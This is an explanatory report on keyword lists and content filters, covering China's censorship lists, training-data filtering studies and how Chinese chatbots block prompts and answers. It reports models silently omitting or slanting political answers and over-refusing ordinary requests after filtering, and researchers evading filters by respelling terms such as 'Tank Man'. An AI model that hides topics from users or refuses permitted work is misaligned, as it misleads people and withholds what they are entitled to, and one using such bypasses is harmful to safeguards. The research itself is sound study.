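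Their method first combines the keywords into a branching diagram, in which words that start with the same letters share a path. In their example, the keywords are "he", "she", "his" and "hers". One branch begins with "h" and another with "s". The "h" branch splits into "he" and "hi", and "he" continues to "hers".

The program then reads the text one letter at a time. After each letter, it keeps the longest run of recent letters that could be the start of a keyword. With the text "ushers", it does this:

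| Letter read | Letters kept | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| u | none | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her | |
| s | hers | hers |

When the program reads the "r", it has kept "she", but no keyword starts with "sher". A simpler program would go back and start again from the "h". This one recorded, while building the diagram, that "she" ends in "he", which is also the start of "hers", so it drops the "s", keeps "he" and adds the "r". The same preparation lets it report "he" and "she" together when it reads the "e".

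For a text of n letters, the program makes fewer than 2n moves, however many keywords there are. "Ushers" takes seven moves, one for each letter and one to drop the "s". A prompt of 1,000 characters would take fewer than 2,000 moves, whether the list had four keywords or 10,000. A longer list needs more memory and takes longer to prepare, but the company only has to prepare it again when the list changes. The method cut the library program's running time to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been.

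The method finds substrings, so it reports "he" inside "ushers". Other rules can use the results of the same pass. A whole-word rule discards matches with letters next to them, and a combination rule checks which terms appeared together. Regular expressions usually need a separate search.

### Testing the list and retiring old terms

A new term can seem safe to add to the list but match many harmless prompts. A company can check for this before it blocks the term by using a setting that only records matches, like the one at AWS. Suppose the term matches 2,000 prompts a day. If an employee reads 50 of them at random and finds 45 harmless, blocking the term would stop roughly 1,800 harmless prompts a day.

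Staff can't find the harmful prompts a list misses by reading its matches, and reading unmatched prompts is slow when harm is rare. At the rate of self-harm content that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic, 1,000 random prompts would contain less than one example on average. A more practical method is to save a collection of known harmful texts, run the old and new versions of the list on it, and read only the texts where the results differ.

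Lists also need deletions, which are easy to neglect. *Measuring Decentralization* found signs of copying in the games' lists, some of which Lantern describes. Special codes from one file format appeared in files of another format, where they had no meaning. Some of the damage came from a list from the Chinese messaging service QQ that leaked in 2004. A term with a stray code in the middle will probably never match anything a player types, but it still counts towards the size of the list.

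The same lists had none of the references to events of 2016 and 2017 that Chinese chat apps were blocking at the time. Lantern suggests that regulators may have watched games less closely than chat.

Deleting every term that hasn't matched anything for six months risks removing terms that people use mainly around anniversaries. References to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989, for example, might be rare in December and common the following June. Recording when and why someone added each term makes it easier to decide which ones to delete.

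Making public keyword lists is nobody's job. In spring 2025, the Shutterstock list had 102 open issues on GitHub and had last been changed in August 2024. *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, an unofficial successor, says the original is no longer maintained. The successor merges many lists into one with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its makers note that many of those lists were also unmaintained, and they are still asking native speakers to check the results.

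### Who writes China's lists

*Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), a study by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, gives reasons to doubt that the Chinese government sends companies a list of forbidden words. Officials do issue instructions on how to handle sensitive subjects, and game companies had to submit their keyword lists to regulators. But earlier research on chat and streaming apps had found little overlap between companies' lists.

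Games provided a bigger sample because many of them stored their lists inside the app, where the researchers could extract them. From 836 games, they obtained 132 lists containing 152,114 different keywords. They measured how similar each pair of lists was and tested whether pairs with something in common, such as a developer or a home city, had more similar lists. A correlation of 0 would mean no connection, and a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect one.

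Many games in the first sample shared no publisher or developer with any other game, so the researchers repeated the study with games from selected companies. This gave them 167 lists.

| What the games had in common | Correlation, first sample | Correlation, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's city | −0.014 | not reported |
| Developer's city | −0.007 | not reported |
| Genre | −0.013 | not reported |
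| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.056 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Games from the same city didn't have similar lists, which suggests that city or provincial officials didn't write them. The effect of the approval date disappeared in the second sample. Only the publisher and the developer correlated with list similarity in both samples, and the developer seems to have mattered more. According to Lantern, the publisher's correlation fell to 0.047 and 0.064 once the researchers controlled for shared developers. When they controlled for shared publishers instead, the developer's correlation remained higher, at 0.095 and 0.13.

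These correlations are small, partly because few pairs of games share a developer, which limits how high the correlations can go. Still, a shared developer doesn't guarantee a shared list. The lists also suggest that companies had some freedom in choosing words, since some contained the names of rival games, such as Ragnarok Online, which censors are unlikely to have requested.

Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018), in *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, searched GitHub in 2016 and found a larger and even more varied collection of 1,054 Chinese keyword lists, with 215,007 different keywords. The median list had 1,026 entries, about a tenth of the minimum that China now recommends for AI services. A few terms were very common, such as "Falun", which was in 689 lists, and a crude word for penis, which was in 703.

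Beyond those favourites, the lists had little in common. The researchers measured Jaccard similarity, the number of terms two lists share divided by the number of distinct terms across both. Two lists of 1,000 words with 200 in common would score 200 ÷ 1,800, or 11%. A long list made by merging several shorter ones would score low against each of them, even if it contained all their words. The researchers therefore also measured how much of one list appeared in the other, and again found little overlap.

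The researchers couldn't explain where the lists came from. Most seemed too long for one programmer to write and too different to have a common source. Only 524 of the 1,054 lists were unique, so some were clearly copied, although some duplicates may have come from copies of the same project.

A government can still get the censorship it wants without choosing the keywords, by telling companies to block incitement to separatism and punishing those that fail. Knockel (2018), in *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Censorship in Three Industry Segments*, likewise concluded that the burden of choosing what to censor fell largely on companies. Because companies largely made their own choices, a sentence blocked in one app could easily pass in another.

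The evidence is almost a decade old and comes from games and hobby projects. China's AI companies now have a shared set of 31 risks and recommended quotas, which may have made their lists more alike, or just longer. Most AI services keep their lists on their own servers, where researchers can't reach them. Models that run on a user's device may be an exception, because people can eventually decrypt a list stored on a phone, as they did with Apple's.

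## Screening training data

Under China's national standard, a company has to inspect a source of training data before downloading it. A source can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The company takes a random sample, and if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not use the source. After downloading, the company samples the data again and must leave the source out of training if the share of such content exceeds 5%.

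"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly covers the 29 risks in groups A.1 to A.4, so harm to the national image counts towards the limit just as pornography does. The Chinese edition of a foreign newspaper could probably exceed the limit because of its politics pages alone.

The Standardization Administration of China set no minimum size for these samples. If a company checks only 20 pages, a site where 10% of the pages are bad has a 39% chance of passing. The result also depends on what counts as one source. A forum with 6% bad pages fails on its own, but the same pages could pass as part of a large open dataset if the rest is clean enough to keep the total below 5%.

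The company must then filter all the data it has kept. Appendix B of the standard, which is for reference, describes how to test the result. People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must pass.

### What 4,000 items can show

For a dataset that scores 96%, the standard error of the manual check is

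√(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 95.4% and 96.6%. This is precise enough for the purpose, because a dataset with a true rate of 95% would pass only about twice in a thousand attempts.

The check is much worse at finding rare material. Suppose one document in 100,000 explains how to make a nerve agent. A collection of a billion documents would contain 10,000 of them, but a sample of 4,000 would have a 96% chance of containing none. Finding no bad documents of any kind in the sample would establish, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.075% of the collection is bad, or up to about 750,000 documents in a billion.

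The 4,000 items also cover text as a whole, with no minimum for each language. If 1% of a company's text is in Tibetan, reviewers will see about 40 Tibetan items.

Data filtered with a keyword list will always pass a machine check that uses the same list, because the filter has already removed every match. Neither check covers the documents that the filter deleted, so a company could score 100% even if its filter had removed a large amount of useful medical advice.

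### What C4 lost

Outsiders can rarely study what a company deleted from its training data. C4, a collection that Google's engineers cleaned with Shutterstock's list of rude words, is an exception because its source and filtering scripts were public. The source was an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made with every cleaning step except the word list, counting the text in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

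| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cleaned, without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4, with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. On these figures, the average deleted page had about 1,400 tokens and the average surviving page about 430. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule that drops a page for a single match removes long pages more often than short ones.

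Much of the deleted text had nothing to do with sex. The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics.

To find out which people the deleted pages mentioned, the researchers searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how much more often each coincided with deletion than it would by chance. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with deletion, much stronger than terms for race. The researchers also read a random sample of 50 deleted pages for "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The other pages were presumably what Google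 wanted to remove. The sample is small, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely dialect of American English, using a model trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data on race.

| Variety of English | Pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
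| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English, or roughly 250,000 out of 365 million.

These figures may overstate the difference, because the model classified pages by their words. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a page containing it was certain to be deleted and more likely to be labelled African American English. Still, this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 42% and 6.2%.

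Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web text. They expected models trained on the filtered text to work badly for the people whose text was removed, but they didn't test this by training models with and without the list.

### Seven filters compared

C4 shows the effect of one list on one collection, whereas Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. They found the names of real people in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The average sample had about 128,000 mentions. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

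| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
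| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of Western men, but the effect on the whole sample was small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by calculation from these figures, 21.2% afterwards. Far more of the imbalance came from the web text itself than from the filter. However, the researchers removed single sentences, whereas C4's rule deleted whole pages and would have removed more mentions of everyone.

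The average also doesn't show who was affected. Among Western women, the filters most often removed the occupation "pornographic actor", which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" moved into the top five. A company might be happy to lose the sentences about pornographic actors, even if removing them makes women rarer in the data.

The Shutterstock list's most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, so the list may have removed some men only because of what they were called. The Hatebase list, a collection of slurs, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". "Married to" is common in ordinary biographies, and "slave" is hard to avoid in a history of slavery.

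The classifiers also disagreed with each other. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but they had only about 950 in common. Perspective flagged 459, and Profanity-check also flagged 90% of those. Some of the disagreement comes from where the researchers set the thresholds. Even so, a company choosing between these classifiers would also be choosing which kinds of harm to remove, perhaps without realising it.

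The last two filters in the table are designed to keep good writing, not to target harmful text directly, and the text they keep isn't necessarily less toxic. The filter based on Reddit's popular pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged, so deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones.

In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would have deleted each of 500 sentences from the web. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The classifier used for Dolma, an open training collection, had flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to reveal tiny blood clots, and one student worried about losing health information.

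The 88.5% comes from a sample that deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so it isn't an error rate for training data in general. Two students also can't represent everyone's idea of harm, though they agreed with each other 85% of the time.

### What companies disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and sorted the filtering methods into eight types, from word lists and blocked web addresses to using only trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Reports on the earliest models barely considered harmful text. A second generation of reports described the filters in detail, sometimes with published code. The researchers credit this change to a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, although C4 is older than the critique. More recent reports have tended to be vague. Google's report on its Gemma models,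 for example, mentioned "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without giving the rules. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any method.

The researchers took this as a sign that developers had lost interest in filtering training data and preferred to correct models afterwards. That may have been true for a while, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the practice as increasingly common, citing reports from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. The details are still missing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model released in November, covers safety filtering in one paragraph. The developers removed pornographic material and some personal data, but the paragraph doesn't give the amounts.

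### Using a word list to choose what a classifier reads

Developers can combine the two kinds of filter by flagging suspicious documents with a word list, which takes little compute, and then using a more accurate classifier to select which of those to delete.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this design in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to build a model that knew little about biological weapons, so that anyone who downloaded it would struggle to retrain it to help with them. To avoid handling dangerous material, they instead used research papers and exam questions on related but less harmful biology.

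The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and a second round refined the list.
2. The software searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which accounted for nearly 92% of the main training data.
3. A classifier scored the remaining 8.4%, and the software deleted documents that scored above a threshold.

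The amount deleted depended heavily on the classifier's threshold. At 0.5, the filter deleted 0.94% of the main training data, or about one in nine of the documents the list had picked out. If the classifier was right at that threshold, the list alone would have deleted mostly harmless documents. The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, so they set the threshold at about 0.01 in their main tests of the classifier.

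The models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on differently filtered data. Training had a long main stage and a short final stage with more specialised text. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly. In the second biology test, the model didn't see the answer options together, which made it harder to guess by elimination.

| Main stage | Final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
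|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, all the filtered models scored about the same as guessing, roughly 25%. The list alone removed this knowledge as effectively as the list and classifier together. Adding the classifier seems to have preserved slightly more general knowledge, but two of the filtered models also beat the unfiltered one, so some of these small differences may be chance.

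The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on biology papers, over ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods. They could still answer questions when the prompt included the relevant text, however, so a filtered model with a search tool may be able to look up the missing information.

The full two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. About half of that computation went on generating examples to train the classifier. Running the classifier on the main data took 0.2% of the training compute, because the word list meant that most documents didn't have to go through it. Without the list, the classifier would have had to process up to twelve times as many documents, raising that figure to perhaps 2.6%. The list made a useful saving, but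 a developer with the resources for the training run could probably have done without it.

### Deleting words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page about the bleeding cut. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant tokens, which are words or parts of words. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked medical tokens using the words on both sides, because "virus", for example, can refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford then either hid those tokens from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them.

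In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, deleting whole documents set back medical learning as much as cutting the computing power for training about 30-fold. Hiding individual tokens had the same effect as cutting it more than 7,000-fold. At smaller scales, too, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Both methods depend on finding most of the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that good labels are hard to obtain at this scale, and that filtering fails if developers find only half of the harmful examples. Rathi and Radford were more optimistic. They found that a poor classifier could still make a useful filter if they lowered its threshold, trading precision for recall, and trained the model for long enough. Lowering the threshold also deletes more harmless text, and losing harmless medical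 text matters less in an experiment than in a real chatbot.

### Does deleting toxic text help?

Most word lists for filtering training data target insults and obscenity. The benefits of deleting such text are less clear than those of deleting text about biology, because a model that has never read an insult will rarely produce one but may also fail to recognise one.

Longpre and colleagues reported this trade-off in 2024. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary of the study, removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the effect of deliberately adding toxic text. Before any correction, a model's output became more toxic as the toxic share of its training data rose, up to 20%. But two techniques for reducing toxicity, prompting and adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, both worked better on a model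 trained with 10% toxic data than on one trained with clean data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that filtering works on knowledge but not on tendencies. Instructions for growing a virus appear in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work them out, but it can learn to be rude from almost anywhere because rudeness requires no special knowledge.

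Rathi and Radford offer a more mechanical explanation. If a filter removes medicine from the training data, the model can learn to refuse medical questions because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a nasty way, so its vocabulary doesn't set it apart. Rathi and Radford's experiments support the part about medicine. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models with hidden medical tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, and their refusals of ordinary requests were not noticeably more frequent. But the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

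Deleting whole documents worked less well here, because the resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Some evidence supports deleting toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes experiments on a small training set in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly hurt its performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced bias less but hurt performance equally, so the drop in performance came from having less text.

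The same researchers also had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten sentences introduced the larger model's biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting worked better, greatly reducing toxicity while preserving most of the original meaning. Rewriting could keep pages that a word list would delete, but a company would have to run a language model on all the text it wanted to keep.

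These findings conflict less than they seem to. The BabyLM experiments measured bias during initial training, while *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found that toxic data helped mainly after further correction. Nearly all commercial chatbots go through such correction, so the second result is probably more relevant to them. It gives companies a reason to keep some toxic text, although the experiments don't establish how much a large commercial model needs. There is a stronger case for deleting text that contains specific dangerous knowledge.

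### Text that censors reached first

Many political facts are also specific knowledge, so a filter could plausibly remove them in the same way. A Chinese model trained without any account of the Tiananmen Square massacre could produce little about it, however cleverly someone asked. Foreign companies' models can have similar gaps even if the companies filter nothing political, because Chinese censors and cautious authors removed the text before anyone collected it.

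A model trained on the text that remains after censorship may be less likely to express the views that censors prohibit. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls this censorship bias and tests for it by comparing answers to the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese characters. Text in simplified characters is more likely to have passed through mainland China's censorship, because the mainland uses them while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones.

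They also built a classifier to measure how closely an answer resembled censored text. According to Lantern, they trained it on articles from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, and the Chinese Wikipedia. It might have learned only the two encyclopaedias' house styles, so the researchers tested it on news. It identified 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of Chinese-language *New York Times* articles as uncensored.

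The researchers found evidence of bias in all seven models they tested, which came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Answers in simplified Chinese tended to be more neutral, less opinionated and closer to censored text. According to Lantern's summary, each model showed a significant difference on at least one of several measures. This is weak evidence of bias in any single model, because an unbiased model would fail at least one test by chance about 19% of the time if given four independent tests. All seven models failing by chance is much less likely. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

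The training data contains censored text. Lantern reports that the researchers searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325. Asking questions in English and requesting answers in Chinese reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Comparing scripts can't prove that censorship caused the differences, since people in Taiwan and the mainland might write differently about politics even without it. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the causal link more directly in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched open training collections for state-coordinated media, ran training experiments, and then tested commercial models, which gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English.

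*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western models also did worse in Chinese than in English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. It attributes the gap to censored text and to two causes that would exist without censorship: the mainland's much larger population and Taiwan's strict copyright law, which discourages developers from using Taiwanese writing.

The company that builds a model seems to affect its political answers more than the language of the question does. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, and these differences were larger than those between answers to Chinese and English questions. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive questions, so it's unlikely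 that the Chinese models were simply worse. Chinese companies both filter training data and train models to refuse, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

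## Screening prompts and answers in a running service

Retraining a model takes too long to block a new slogan the same day, so companies also put filters around the live service. These can check the user's prompt, any web search results and the model's answer. At each point, the company has to decide how long to keep the user waiting and what to do when the filter finds something.

Checking the prompt is the cheapest option, because the company doesn't pay to generate an answer if the prompt is blocked. But the filter has to predict what the answer would be. Checking the search results allows a better prediction, since the model will draw on those pages. Only a check on the answer covers the words the user would read, but by then the company has paid for all the earlier steps.

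### Delay against exposure

Suppose a model writes a 400-word answer at 40 words a second, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The company could check the whole answer before showing it, check and release it 40 words at a time, or show each word as the model writes it and run the checks in the background.

| Method | Wait for the first words | Most text shown before its check finishes |
|---|---|---|
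| Hold the whole answer | 10.2 seconds | none |
| Hold each piece of 40 words | 1.2 seconds | none |
| Show words at once | almost none | 48 words |

The 48 words in the last row are a full piece plus the eight words the model writes during the check. The full answer takes about ten seconds to appear with any of these methods, but most people would rather read during that time than stare at a blank screen.

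When a service releases an answer in checked pieces, the filter has to approve each piece without knowing what comes next. "Mix the two powders slowly" could come from a recipe for pancakes or for explosives. A classifier can keep the context by rereading the whole answer at every check, but for a 400-word answer checked every 40 words, it would read 2,200 words in total.

Keyword lists don't have this problem, because Aho and Corasick's algorithm never rereads text. The service only needs to hold back the last few letters while they could still be the start of a listed term. The user never sees the complete term, although they may have read a paragraph leading up to it.

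### Five Chinese chatbots

Ablove and colleagues studied which of these arrangements Chinese companies use. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, their software typed each question into a new chat on each of five services, with web search on, and repeated this five times. The researchers recorded what appeared on the screen and decrypted what the server sent to the browser.

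The table counts the questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service (company) | English | Simplified | Traditional | Total of 240 | Most common place to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | answer (62%) |
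| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | prompt (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | prompt (89%) |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, although the same laws apply to both. This fits the earlier evidence from games and chat apps that companies themselves make many of the choices about what to block. The difference doesn't mean that Doubao was more open, because evasive answers and answers that gave the official line didn't count as blocks.

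The totals also make the blocking look more consistent than it was. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but it blocked only 42% of its tests (504 of 1,200).

Most of this variation came from the output filters. At the input stage, if DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked that question in all five runs. But of the 349 cases in which a service blocked its own answer to a question, it did so in all five runs in only 29. The model words its answer differently on each run, and only some versions contain text that triggers the filter. If a question's answers triggered the filter 60% of the time, all five would be blocked only about 8% of the time, which is also the proportion observed.

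Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also blocked some questions after searching the web. In one test of Kimi, the researchers spelled "Tank Man", the name for the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square, backwards. The prompt passed the input filter, and Kimi decoded the name and searched for it. The service then blocked the question because of the search results.

Searching may have made DeepSeek's blocks more likely. Excluding questions blocked at the input stage, DeepSeek answered 88% of the time without a search and 22% of the time with one. However, the service determined when to search and may have done so mainly for more sensitive questions. Qwen answered slightly more often after a search.

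### "Who is the leader of China?"

The three services that most clearly blocked this question did so in different ways. Kimi rejected the prompt in simplified Chinese in every run but accepted it in traditional characters. A keyword list containing only simplified characters would produce this result, though the researchers couldn't tell whether that was the cause.

DeepSeek accepted the prompt and then withdrew its answer in at least four of the five runs in each language. This was unusually consistent for an output filter, probably because any correct answer has to include the name Xi Jinping.

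Qwen's traffic shows the whole process for the English version:

1. The input filter let the question through.
2. The server sent an answer to the browser in small pieces. It named Xi as the leader and president, and said that he had significant influence because of his position in the Communist Party.
3. The output filter flagged the text, and the server sent an error code.
4. The browser replaced the answer with a message about a problem connecting to Qwen, followed by a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

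Chinese officials probably wouldn't dispute that answer. A filter triggered by the leader's name blocks school textbook facts along with insults, and Alibaba may have preferred losing those facts to letting insults through.

The complete answer had also reached the user's device before the service withdrew it. All five services sent at least part of an answer before an output block, and the withdrawn answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as normal ones. Baidu-Chat sent the full text with an instruction for the browser to display only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. When a service blocked a question after a search, it had already sent the links, an average of 27 per search for Kimi. Ordinary users would rarely see any of this, although an answer sometimes appeared briefly on the screen before it vanished.

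### Were these keyword lists?

The researchers also tried to find out what triggered the input filters. They used software to pick out names and places from each blocked question, asked their experts for sensitive terms when the software found none, and sent every combination of these terms to the service without the rest of the sentence. Every question blocked at the input stage, and every question Baidu-Chat blocked just before searching, contained at least one combination that was blocked on its own.

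Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, as they might if they used a separate keyword list for each language. Qwen, for example, blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty when asked in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese.

However, a classifier could produce the same results, since it might also block a message containing only "Tiananmen" and "1989". A better test would put each combination into dozens of harmless sentences. A keyword list would block all of them, while a good classifier would let most through.

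The four services other than Baidu-Chat all rejected two questions in both Chinese scripts. One was "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the other asked for the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June (31 days in May plus four). The researchers got every blocked question past the filters by changing the spelling or substituting words.

These findings describe the services in March 2025. Tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan a few weeks earlier found the same kinds of blocking, but the study didn't include tests from mainland China, where most of the users are. The services also changed quickly. Ablove and colleagues later reported that Baidu-Chat had started offering DeepSeek's models, and warned that the leaks of withdrawn text might not last.

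### Filter, refusal or slanted answer

Researchers use several clues to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal:

| Clue | Outside filter | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Error code in the traffic | common | no |
| Answer appears and then vanishes | yes, with an output filter | no |
| Same result every time | usual for prompts, rare for answers | less common |
| Identical wording on different topics | common | possible |
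| Continues when someone runs the model on their own computer | no | yes |

The wording of a refusal is the least reliable of these signs. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They sorted refusals into error messages, "canned" refusals that recur word for word, and refusals the model generated itself, and took the first two as signs of an outside filter.

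But Ablove and colleagues found 36 cases in which DeepSeek's model seems to have written exactly the same refusal itself, with no sign of a filter in the traffic. One was in reply to a question about the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a famine around 1960. Training can evidently teach a model a stock sentence, so counting every identical refusal as filtering will include some that came from the model. Repeating the question helps to tell the two apart, because refusals by the services' models appeared in only about three out of five runs on average.

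If a company has released its model, researchers can run it outside the company's service to see whether restrictions are built into the model itself. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek's R1 in *R1dacted* and found that the restrictions remained. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on restricted topics it left the reasoning blank and went straight to a refusal or a stock statement praising China's position. The researchers collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered this behaviour, after removing any that other companies' models flagged as unsafe. Of these prompts, 2.7% produced a refusal and 97.3% produced a stock statement, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the restricted prompts.

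In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for subtler gaps. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that archives censored Chinese articles, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one. They used DeepSeek's developer interface, which returns the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

Only 12 topics, or 1.9%, led to a hard block. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", which clearly came from a filter. The other eight produced an empty reply, which could have had another cause.

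For another 72 topics (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its words. The user would have seen a fluent reply about something else. According to Qiu and colleagues, most of these topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

The measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. The researchers also tested 20 topics unconnected with Chinese politics and found no such answers. But if R1 dropped ordinary topics as often as sensitive ones, a sample of 20 would still have about a 10% chance of containing none. Their other comparison is more convincing. The share of topic words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer was significantly lower for the sensitive topics.

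A slanted answer is even harder to identify, since it may stay on topic and contain no false statement. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his job, four of the five answers mentioned reports of an affair. The fifth denied that he had been dismissed and called his departure a normal rotation of staff. A single test would have misrepresented Qwen's behaviour, whichever answer it returned.

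Noels and colleagues tried to measure omissions by counting something as missing from a model's answer if at least 80% of the models mentioned it. Baidu's model rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but left out a lot. The evidence for a political motive is thin, because its answers were also short and the models agreed on an accusation of a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

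### Is the refusal political?

Even a clear refusal by a model may have nothing to do with politics. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China, and any company's model might refuse, for example, to help someone plan an attack in Beijing.

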